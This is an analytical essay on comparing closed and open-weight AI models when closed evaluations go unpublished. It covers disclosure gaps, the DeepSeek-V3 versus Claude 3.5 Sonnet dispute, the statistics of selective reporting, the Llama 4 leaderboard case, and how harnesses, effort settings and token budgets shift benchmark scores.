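# Comparing closed frontier AI models with open-weight models when the closed evaluations are unpublished

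## What closed and open developers publish about their models

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Training sets the network's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that hold what the network has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, keeps its weights private, as OpenAI and Google do with their leading models. DeepSeek, an arm of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, publishes its weights online.

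A closed model's weights stay with its developer. Outsiders can use the model, if at all, only through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send the model requests and receive text back. An open-weight model's weights can be downloaded and run by anyone. Calling these models "open source", the more familiar term, would usually overstate their openness, because most developers who publish weights do not publish the training code or the data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Fully open models come with both, but those with three billion parameters used to trail the best open-weight models by a considerable margin on hard tests, according to *Instella* (2025). Closed models' competition comes mainly from open-weight models rather than fully open ones.

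The capability gap is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on a given date. The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Anyone can read the tasks of a public benchmark, so outsiders can repeat the test, but the tasks or their answers can also end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination, and it can raise a model's score without improving the underlying ability. The makers of a private benchmark withhold the tasks from developers. A benchmark is only semi-private if some third parties, such as the companies that serve the models, may have seen the tasks. An internal evaluation is a test that a developer runs on its own models without publishing the tasks, the scores or both.

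### What an outsider can check

Developers of open-weight models usually publish a technical report on a model's design, training and scores. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a "mixture of experts", a network with many sub-networks, only a few of which process each token. It reports that the model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

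Outsiders could check the model's size from its files. Before DeepSeek had announced anything, the programmer Simon Willison looked at them and found 685 billion parameters in 687.9 gigabytes, with 256 experts, 8 of them in use at a time. The files use about one byte per parameter, which fits the 8-bit number format that DeepSeek describes in its report. The 14 billion parameters beyond DeepSeek's stated size probably belong to a module for predicting several tokens at once, which is included with the main network. Anyone with enough hardware, or with an account at a firm that hosts open-weight models, can also check DeepSeek's scores by running the same tasks on the same weights.

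The main document for a closed model is its system card, or model card, in which the developer reports tests of the model, most of which it ran itself. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, for instance, claims record results for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in real software), TAU-bench (completing tasks as an agent) and OSWorld (operating a computer from screenshots). While Anthropic offered the model, customers could repeat such tests through the API, but they could not find out how large the model was. DeepSeek's comparison of its model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet has dashes for Claude's architecture and parameter count.

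Like Anthropic, other developers also withhold information about their models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recounts that OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* regularly scores AI companies on what they disclose. In 2025, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about the model.

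Open-weight releases also leave gaps, because the weights are the end state of a training run and carry no reliable record of how it went. Outsiders cannot confirm DeepSeek's statements that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and that the run never suffered an irrecoverable failure. They also cannot learn how many earlier experiments failed, and DeepSeek says that its published cost excludes prior research. OpenAI was even vaguer about its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, and described the training data only as "trillions of tokens". Existing techniques for proving what went into a training run offer only probabilistic assurance, according to *OPEN-1B* (2026), a paper on a small model built for full auditing.

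On average, developers of open-weight models still disclose more. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper behind the Stanford scores, the five companies with open-weight flagships outscored the eight with closed ones in every domain. Disclosure varies a good deal between companies, though, and the same paper rates the best-known open developers as quite opaque. Meta, for example, issued no technical report for Llama 4 (Stanford, 2025).

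The missing training data is the most important of these gaps for comparing capabilities. Re-running a mathematics benchmark can confirm that DeepSeek-V3 solves 90% of the problems, but without the training data it is hard to check whether the model was trained on them.

### DeepSeek-V3 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a version with additional training in step-by-step reasoning, in January. R1 caused the public stir, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He called V3 the real innovation of the two and acknowledged that it came close to the best US models on some important tasks, at a lower cost. But he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "remains notably ahead in many internal and external evals", and he singled out real-world coding. He concluded that DeepSeek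 had produced "a model close to the performance of US models 7-10 months older".

DeepSeek had already published a comparison of the same two models. Its staff ran Claude through Anthropic's API, ran V3 themselves, and capped every answer at 8,192 tokens. Five of the results, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions across many subjects | 88.3 | 88.5 |
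| GPQA Diamond | doctoral-level science questions | 65.0 | 59.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software | 50.8 | 42.0 |
| Aider polyglot | programming exercises in six languages | 45.3 | 49.6 |
| MATH-500 | mathematics problems | 78.3 | 90.2 |

V3 scores higher in 16 of the table's 22 rows, though by less than a point in four of those. Amodei's remark that V3 was stronger "on some very narrow tasks" is hard to reconcile with that count, unless one regards mathematics, competitive programming and Chinese-language knowledge as very narrow. The table does support him on coding, where Claude leads by almost nine points on SWE-bench Verified, and DeepSeek writes that its model trails Claude in engineering tasks.

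Outsiders could test all of this in January 2025, and some did. Paul Gauthier, who runs the leaderboard of the coding tool Aider, tested a preview of V3 on his polyglot benchmark. Willison reported that it scored 48.4%, close to DeepSeek's own figure of 49.6% and ahead of the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek also did not understate that Claude version's score on SWE-bench Verified. It reported 50.8%, while Anthropic's own figure was 49%, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

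Readers could not check the part of Amodei's sentence about internal evaluations in this way, because he did not name the evaluations, describe their tasks, say how many there were or give any margins.

Amodei's "7-10 months" is based on training dates, but outsiders can see only release dates. He dated Sonnet's training to between 9 and 12 months before he wrote, and V3's to November and December 2024, about two months before he wrote, which leaves a gap of 7 to 10 months. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet is dated June 20, 2024, in its API name, six months before V3's release, and the upgraded version is dated October 22, two months before. Amodei seems to have meant the June model when he gave Sonnet's age, since he places its release 15 months after that of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. But the Sonnet that beats V3 on software repair in DeepSeek's table is the October version. Anthropic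 reported a score of 33.4% for the June version on that benchmark, below V3's 42.0%, though the comparison is rough because the two companies did not necessarily use the same software around the model. The age and the coding lead may therefore belong to two different models with the same name.

Both companies had an interest in the answer. Amodei's company sold the model he was defending, and he was arguing that DeepSeek's success did not weaken the case for controls on chip exports to China. DeepSeek was presenting a new model and chose the tests, which did not include TAU-bench or OSWorld, two benchmarks Anthropic had featured for Claude. Each company's concessions therefore deserve more weight than its claims in its own favor. Amodei called DeepSeek's engineering innovations genuine and impressive, and DeepSeek reported that its model was behind on software engineering, so the two companies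 largely agreed about coding.

### Do a closed model's scores support a comparison?

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a closed model supports comparison with other models "only in principle". A provider can change a closed model without announcing it. They note that on one test of recognising prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. The API also returns the output of a whole system, which may include hidden instructions, filters or search tools, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a score is due to the model itself. Outsiders also mostly get only text, without the probabilities the model gave to other possible answers, which many careful tests need. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that claims about a closed model's performance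 should not be taken at face value without convincing evidence that these problems have been addressed, and that reported performance alone is generally no reason to prefer a closed model to an open-weight one.

Outsiders can still test a closed model through its interface, as DeepSeek and Gauthier did. Aider publishes the command, date and cost of such runs, so a reader with an API account can repeat them while the model is still offered. A scientist who wants to explain why one network reasons better than another needs to study the network by itself. But the objection about surrounding components matters much less to someone asking whether the best closed product outperforms the best downloadable model, because that person wants the score of the whole product, including its hidden instructions. Michaelov and colleagues largely agree. They write that if versions were stable, one could compare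 closed models as complete commercial products, but not explain why one does better. They also accept a high score from a closed model as proof that some system can do the task.

The reply is weakest on stable versions. A dated name, such as the Sonnet of October 22, 2024, identifies one particular release but doesn't keep it available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as retired on October 28, 2025, about a year after the upgrade, and requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic acknowledges there that researchers lose access for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models available again. Amazon's and Google's cloud services, which also sell Claude, set their own retirement dates. Anyone who kept a copy of V3 can still repeat its column of DeepSeek's table, but nobody can now repeat the Claude column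 on Anthropic's platforms.

Access through an interface also doesn't let outsiders run a developer's internal evaluations. In January 2025, customers could ask Claude 3.5 Sonnet their own questions, but they couldn't test it on the internal evaluation questions that Amodei's claim partly relied on, because only Anthropic had them.

### Released, restricted and unreleased models

So far "closed" has meant a model on sale, but the term is much broader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists release options ranging from fully closed models, which users cannot interact with at all (its example is Google's Flamingo), through API access, to downloadable weights and fully open release. A statement that open-weight models trail closed ones by some number of points or months can therefore refer to any of three comparisons, which writers often fail to distinguish.

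One kind of comparison is between an open-weight model and a closed model that any customer can use. Outsiders could run both V3 and Sonnet on the same tasks, for example.

Another comparison sets the open-weight model against a closed model that the developer offers only to selected testers. People outside the developer then have scores, which is somewhat useful, but what the public learns depends on whom the developer chose and what it lets them publish. A rival such as DeepSeek, which could buy access to Sonnet, may be unable to add the restricted model to its table.

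In the remaining case, only the developer can run the closed model, so outsiders must rely on what it reports. Such models were also at issue in the dispute of January 2025. Amodei denied a rumour that Anthropic had used a larger or more expensive model in training Sonnet, but he also wrote that both DeepSeek and the US companies use their spare chips partly for research and sometimes "to train larger models that are not yet ready". Outsiders could not know how V3 would have compared with those models.

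Developers of open-weight models also have unreleased models. DeepSeek used an internal version of R1 to write part of V3's training data, so it had a stronger reasoning model before the public could download R1 in January. Comparing Anthropic's unreleased models with DeepSeek's released ones would have overstated the gap between the two companies, even if it correctly described what the public could download.

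## What an unpublished evaluation result can prove

A result is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds in favor of the claim by ten, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The same test applies to statements about results. Amodei's remark that Claude 3.5 Sonnet led DeepSeek-V3 in many internal and external evaluations supports the claim that Sonnet was the better model only to the extent that he was more likely to make it if the claim was true than if it was false.

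### Leading on many tests

Suppose a developer has 20 independent tests, and its model and a rival's are equally capable, so that each model leads on any given test with probability 1/2. The chance that the developer leads on at least five tests is

P(X ≥ 5) = 1 − (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.994

where the numbers in brackets count the ways of leading on none, one, two, three or four tests. A developer with no advantage could therefore almost always say truthfully that it leads on five tests, which many people would call "many". Even a developer with a worse model, one that leads on each test with a probability of only 30%, would have five or more wins to report 76% of the time.

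More demanding statements are stronger evidence. The table compares a case in which the two models are equal with one in which the developer's model is better and has an 80% chance of leading on each test.

| Statement about 20 tests | Probability if the models are equal | Probability if the developer is ahead | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We lead on at least 5" | 99.4% | almost 100% | 1.006 |
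| "We lead on at least 15" | 2.1% | 80% | 39 |
| "We lead on all 20" | 0.0001% | 1.2% | 12,000 |

These ratios hold only if the developer named the 20 tests before it saw the results. A developer that ran 40 tests could leave out the ones it lost and report 20 wins out of 20. If the two models were equally good, it would win at least 20 of the 40 tests 56% of the time. So a reader needs to know how many tests the developer ran and how many it won, and Amodei gave neither number.

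Real tests are also not independent. If most of the 20 are coding tests, a model that is good at coding will tend to win them together. Suppose the score differences follow a normal distribution and any two have a correlation of 0.5. We can then write the difference on test i as a multiple of Zᵢ − Z₀, where Z₀ is a random draw shared by all the tests and Zᵢ is a draw for that test alone. The developer's model leads wherever Zᵢ exceeds Z₀. If the models are equally good, Z₀ is equally likely to take any rank among the 21 draws, so every number of wins from 0 to 20 is equally likely.

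An equal model's chance of at least five wins then falls from 99% to 16/21, or 76%. Its chance of winning all 20 rises from about one in a million to 1/21, or almost 5%. The better model from the table would win all 20 about 28% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for winning all 20 falls from 12,000 to about 6. If the tests are perfectly correlated, they amount to a single test, and an equal model wins all 20 half the time.

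### Reporting the best margins

Developers usually report margins as well as wins. Suppose again that there is no true gap, and that the differences on 20 independent tests are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The average over all 20 will usually lie within a point or two of zero. If the developer publishes only its five best results, however, a model with no advantage will show an average lead of about 6 points. This is because the five largest of 20 such differences are on average 1.87, 1.41, 1.13, 0.92 and 0.75 standard deviations above zero, and the mean of those values is 1.21. The single best test would show a lead of about 9 points on average.

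A standard deviation of 5 points is reasonable. In DeepSeek's comparison of V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score differences on MMLU, GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified, Aider polyglot and MATH-500 have a standard deviation of about 8 points. Quoting only accurate scores, someone could put Claude ahead by an average of 7 points by reporting just GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, or put V3 ahead by an average of more than 5 by reporting just the other three.

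Correlation between the tests reduces this effect, because variation that shifts every score equally gives the developer no advantage in choosing which results to publish. If every pair of tests has correlation ρ, the expected lead on the best five is about 6 × √(1 − ρ) points, which is 4.3 at a correlation of 0.5. But correlation also makes the complete record less reliable. At 0.5, the standard deviation of the average over all 20 tests is 3.6 points, compared with 1.1 if the tests are uncorrelated, so a developer that published everything could still show a sizeable lead by luck.

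How much a selected lead proves depends on why the models' scores differ. A lead caused by noise in a single run will mostly disappear when someone repeats the tests, while one caused by the models' different strengths will persist, but only on tasks like the selected ones. Claude's coding lead seems to be the lasting kind, since DeepSeek's own table shows Claude ahead on software repair. The lead supports the claim that Claude was better at software repair, but it is much weaker evidence that Claude was better overall.

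### Does silence mean bad news?

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers what buyers should infer when a seller may withhold information but may not lie. His example is a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. A seller with 100 apples will say so to get the best price. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 will also speak up, and so on down to the empty box. After this process, called unravelling, buyers assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. They also read vague statements at their minimum. "At least six apples" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven.

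When a developer says in an informal essay that it leads on "many" tests, that word is weak evidence that it doesn't lead on most of them. The argument that it would otherwise have said "most" also depends on conditions that internal evaluations don't meet.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman with N pieces of data about a product, provided that the buyer can detect any withholding. It also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces. The salesman then reports the k most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A reader could likewise assume that the results left out of a table of benchmark scores are no better than the worst result in it. Milgrom's buyer, however, knows N. The paper suggests studying a seller whose N the buyer cannot verify, but does not explore that case. That case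 applies here because nobody outside Anthropic knew how many internal evaluations it had run on the two models.

Grossman's argument also requires claims that a third party can verify. A diamond seller can guarantee a weight, but nobody can verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. In Grossman's model, buyers ignore a claim that comes without a guarantee. Applying this fully to Amodei would be too harsh, because Grossman assumes a seller who has no long-term relationship with his buyers. Anthropic sells to many of the same customers month after month, and they would notice if a model advertised as better at coding turned out worse. Its claims about coding therefore deserve some weight, and its claims about skills that customers rarely use deserve less.

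Unravelling also fails when disclosure is costly, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) summarises his result that a manager discloses information above some threshold of quality and withholds it below. For example, suppose quality is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs the seller c. If every seller below a threshold t stays silent, their average quality is t/2, so buyers will pay them t/2. A seller at the threshold must gain equally from disclosing and staying silent, so t − c = t/2. This gives t = 2c, so the threshold rises with the cost of disclosure.

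If disclosure costs 10, only sellers with quality below 20 stay silent, so silence indicates low quality. At a cost of 30, the threshold rises to 60 and silent sellers have an average quality of 30. At a cost of 50, nobody discloses and buyers learn nothing from silence. Silence is also weaker evidence if the seller may not have the information, because a developer with a bad result can then be mistaken for one that never ran the test.

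### Reasons for keeping a test private

How much a reader can infer from an unpublished evaluation depends on the drawbacks publishing it would have had. Developers have at least three legitimate reasons for withholding a test.

One reason not to publish a test is contamination, which can spoil the test for the developer's next model as well as for its rivals'. *GardenBench* (2026), a paper on a daily test of language models, relays the complaint that most benchmarks either publish all their code and data, and so risk contamination, or report their findings selectively.

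A company may also leave evaluation results unpublished to protect trade secrets, since its internal tests can reveal which skills it is trying to improve and what its customers ask for. Michaelov and colleagues attribute the growing scarcity of information about commercial models partly to the wish to preserve competitive advantages.

Some tests also contain material that could help an attacker, such as the questions, and sometimes answers, used to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). Reporting practices varied considerably between developers, and the paper suggests that security concerns may discourage them from publishing sample items.

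These are mostly reasons for withholding the tasks, and they seldom prevent a developer from stating how many tests it ran, what skills they covered and by how much its model won. "Our model led on 14 of 20 private coding tests, by an average of three points" would give away no questions. Developers sometimes have reason to withhold scores too. Rivals can use an unreleased model's score to judge how far a company has come, and a high score on a weapons test may be unwelcome publicity, so silence about such a test is not evidence of a weak model. But in general a missing count should make a reader more suspicious than missing tasks, because the count would have been easy to provide. In Amodei's case even that suspicion should be mild, since he was writing about export controls and may have wanted to keep the passage short.

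### The Llama 4 leaderboard case

Open-weight developers also choose which results the public sees. The best-documented case concerns Meta and Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. This gives each AI model i a strength πᵢ, such that i beats j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that these scores now influence how people judge billions of dollars of investment.

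Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) assembled records of about 2 million of these contests for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 to look for models that providers were testing under private names. They found 27 such models from Meta, shortly before it released its open-weight Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Providers could test several variants and publish the score of only one. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 private variants then published a model that took second place.

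Choosing the best of several model variants creates the same selection effect as choosing the best five tests in the example. Each variant's measured score contains some luck, so the highest of several scores is on average too high. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their figures conflict. The body of the paper gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary box gives about 100 points from testing 10.

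"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports results from the real leaderboard, Chatbot Arena. The same model, Aya-Vision-8B, entered twice under different names, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores the researchers chose arbitrarily. By its own analysis, a provider that tests 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks toward zero as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the two identical models' scores have overlapping margins of error.

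The overlap shows that the 17-point difference could be chance, but a provider that picks its highest score benefits from chance. The margins of error in that experiment were roughly 20 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would on average start about 20 points too high. LMArena is right that this advantage shrinks if the published model keeps collecting votes. If a provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the published model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes after release. That would correct most of the inflation due to luck.

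New votes do not help, though, if the leaderboard model differs from the one people can download. The Llama 4 Maverick that ranked second was an experimental version tuned for chat, and Meta released different weights. Singh and colleagues cite this case when they note that nothing guaranteed that the leaderboard version matched the public one. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Private testing does help providers find their best model, as LMArena argues, but users benefit only if the provider releases that model.

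The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues wrote that only a few preferred providers knew they could test many variants. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena was defending its product.

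LMArena and Singh and colleagues disagree less about the data than they appear to. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and said that open models account for 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues count fully open models (8.9% of the data) separately from open-weight ones (29.7%), and together these make 38.6%. Closed models received the remaining 61.4%. The split matters because providers can train on the prompts they receive. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a small model's final training from zero to 70%, its win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts. Its score on MMLU fell slightly. LMArena answered that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and is not the Arena itself, so the experiment doesn't establish how much a provider would gain on the leaderboard.

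Both open-weight and closed models benefited in this case. Meta's selection made an open-weight model look stronger, while nearly all of Google's private variants were closed Gemini models, and closed developers received most of the data.

### Selective reporting in other releases

*GardenBench* says that evaluation happens largely behind closed doors and that providers often publish their own results selectively. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists selective testing and disclosure among the known faults of model reports. Even an external benchmark may be less independent than it appears. When OpenAI announced its o3 model at the end of 2024, it cited a high score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, that OpenAI and the benchmark's maker had agreed to keep the funding quiet until the announcement, and that OpenAI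 had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This doesn't show that the score was wrong, but readers who assumed the test was independent were mistaken.

There is also some evidence that selective reporting has little overall effect on estimates of model capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a statistical model to place AI models and benchmarks on a common scale. It estimates the models' capabilities separately from benchmarks for which at least one leading developer has published a score and from those for which none has. If developers were training for the benchmarks they report, or reporting only flattering ones, models should look stronger on the first group. The difference between the two sets of estimates was not statistically significant when compared with the differences between randomly chosen groups of benchmarks.

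This is reassuring about large, general distortions, but the test can miss narrower ones. A benchmark counts as reported if any leading developer has published a single score on it. If one company publishes a good result and another hides a bad one on the same benchmark, both models' results fall into the reported group, so the comparison can't show that one was hidden. The test also doesn't cover internal evaluations, which outsiders cannot include in either group.

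Selective reporting is harder when rivals report the same tests. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collects the benchmarks from the main results tables of five releases: the closed models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and the Chinese models GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. It assumes that a benchmark is serious evidence of capability if several developers chose it independently. They might all have chosen it because it flatters all of them, but once most developers report a score, customers will notice who doesn't, and Grossman's argument about silence starts to apply. That argument cannot apply in this way to a test that only one company has.

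## How to run open and closed models under the same conditions

Two honest testers can run the same model on the same benchmark and get different scores. DeepSeek's and Anthropic's scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified differed by almost two points, and much larger differences are possible. The capability gap looks wider if testing conditions lower only the open-weight model's score, and narrower if they lower only the closed model's.

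The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has described in some detail how it runs open and closed models under the same conditions. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models on benchmarks it had committed to in advance. It then tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) describes the set-up for that test.

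### Model version and prompt

Testers first have to establish which model they are testing. For a closed model, careful testers request a fixed ("pinned") version where the API offers one. An open-weight model does not change after it is downloaded, but the software that runs it does. For *Are Open Models Catching Up*, the research firm SemiAnalysis ran closed models on pinned API versions and open models with the software and hardware in use when they came out. If a developer has improved a closed model since its release, comparing it with an open model's original weights makes the gap at release look too wide. Meta's leaderboard entry for Llama 4, an unreleased chat-tuned version, made the gap look too narrow.

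The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the version. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt that Z.ai publishes for the model, which asks for an explanation, a short exact answer and a confidence level. GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on three sets of high-school competition problems, within about two points of the best closed model on each. Without the prompt its scores were 5 to 10% lower, so a tester using a generic prompt would have found a clear gap where there is hardly any. CAISI does not explain the effect, but the marking software may have failed to recognise some correct answers because of their form.

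CAISI seems to have used this prompt only for GLM-5.2, because the mathematics scores it reports for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match those it published in May, before GLM-5.2 existed. Using a special prompt for one model could favor that model, but the advantage here must be small, since the other two already scored above 95% on all three sets.

### Tools and harness

A harness is the software, prompts, tools and limits a tester uses to run a model. It matters most in agentic tasks, where the model takes many steps. For most of these tasks, CAISI used the same simple agent for every model, one that comes with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) testing toolkit. The agent is a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and continues.

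CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', which it attributes to its system prompt, agent software and token budget. This has little effect on comparisons within its own table, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% under the same limits. But taking the closed model's score from CAISI and the open model's from its developer would make the gap look too narrow, and doing the reverse would make it look too wide.

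ARC-AGI-3 provides the most dramatic example of a harness effect. It is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses "compaction", which condenses a long conversation so that it can continue. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

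| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the harness changed, and the cost of the run fell from about $26,000 to about $19,000.

OpenAI had already found the likely reason with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has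 an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also support this explanation.

Some readers then compared scores across the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had printed this comparison itself. Astra led Sol by 55 points when both used the same harness, and by 92 points in the mismatched comparison.

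The same mistake in comparing a closed model with an open-weight one would make the gap look far too wide. Even if both models run in the same harness, discarding earlier reasoning will hurt a model trained to rely on it more than a model that wasn't. CAISI preserved the open-weight models' internal reasoning, as their developers recommend. The Astra results cover only a closed model, so they can't show how much an open-weight model would gain on ARC-AGI-3 from keeping its reasoning.

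### Effort, token budgets and attempts

Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points to Astra's score in the Standard harness but less than one point in the Provider Adapter harness. A reader therefore cannot correct for low effort by adding a fixed number of points to a score.

The names of effort settings are not comparable across models either. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, found that GPT-5.5 on "medium" equalled Claude Opus 4.7 on "max" in its Intelligence Index, an average over many tests. The GPT-5.5 run cost about $1,200 and the Claude run about $4,800. Scores can also vary widely between settings of the same model. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a difference of 407 Elo points between the lowest and highest effort settings of Claude Opus 5 on a test of professional work. The highest setting used about eight times as many output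 tokens and, on the usual Elo scale, would beat the lowest about 91% of the time.

According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 runs at "high" effort by default, two settings below the maximum. Testing it at that default against an open-weight model at full effort could understate the gap between the two models. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on "max" and GPT-5.5 on "xhigh".

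Long tasks also need a limit on tokens. CAISI allowed each model 500,000 "weighted tokens" per task on SWE-bench Verified and a million on two harder benchmarks, PortBench (rewriting software tools in another programming language) and CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles). The weighted total is

W = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

where total input counts the same text again each time the agent sends it to the model. Suppose that an agent writes 1,000 tokens at each step, gets 1,000 new ones back from its tools, and sends the model its whole history every time. After n steps, W is about 1,230n + 20n(n − 1). It reaches 500,000 after about 130 steps and a million after about 195, so doubling the budget adds only half as many steps again. A model that writes 3,000 tokens per step would have to stop after about 123 steps on the larger budget.

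An equal token budget therefore favors the more concise model, which may not be the closed one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step of a simulated network attack with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. AISI also checked whether its limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt had affected its results on shorter tasks. When it allowed 50 million tokens per task and used a larger set of tasks, it still matched the open-weight models to the same closed ones.

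Models given the same token budget can cost very different amounts to run. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token attack run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. One Claude run therefore costs as much as 71 DeepSeek runs. If extra runs help, a test with equal token budgets overstates the gap between closed and open models for someone with a fixed sum to spend.

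How much extra runs help depends on how the tester counts attempts. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same 32-step simulated attack. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the most capable publicly released closed models had done so in six and seven (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 is 50 or 60 percentage points behind by average success rate, but level with the closed models if the tester counts only whether a model completes the attack at least once in ten attempts.

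That tie was partly luck. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, it has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only a 10% chance in a single attempt. Giving one model more attempts and keeping its best result therefore skews the comparison in its favor. Artificial Analysis generally avoids this by measuring the share of all attempts that succeed.

### Scoring rules

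Two testers can also score the same work differently. In ExploitBench, a model must turn known faults in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks, and it gets partial credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32% in the joint test under this rule. It would have scored zero if credit required running code of its own choice on the target, the most serious outcome, because it didn't manage that in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models managed it in 20 of the 41 on average.

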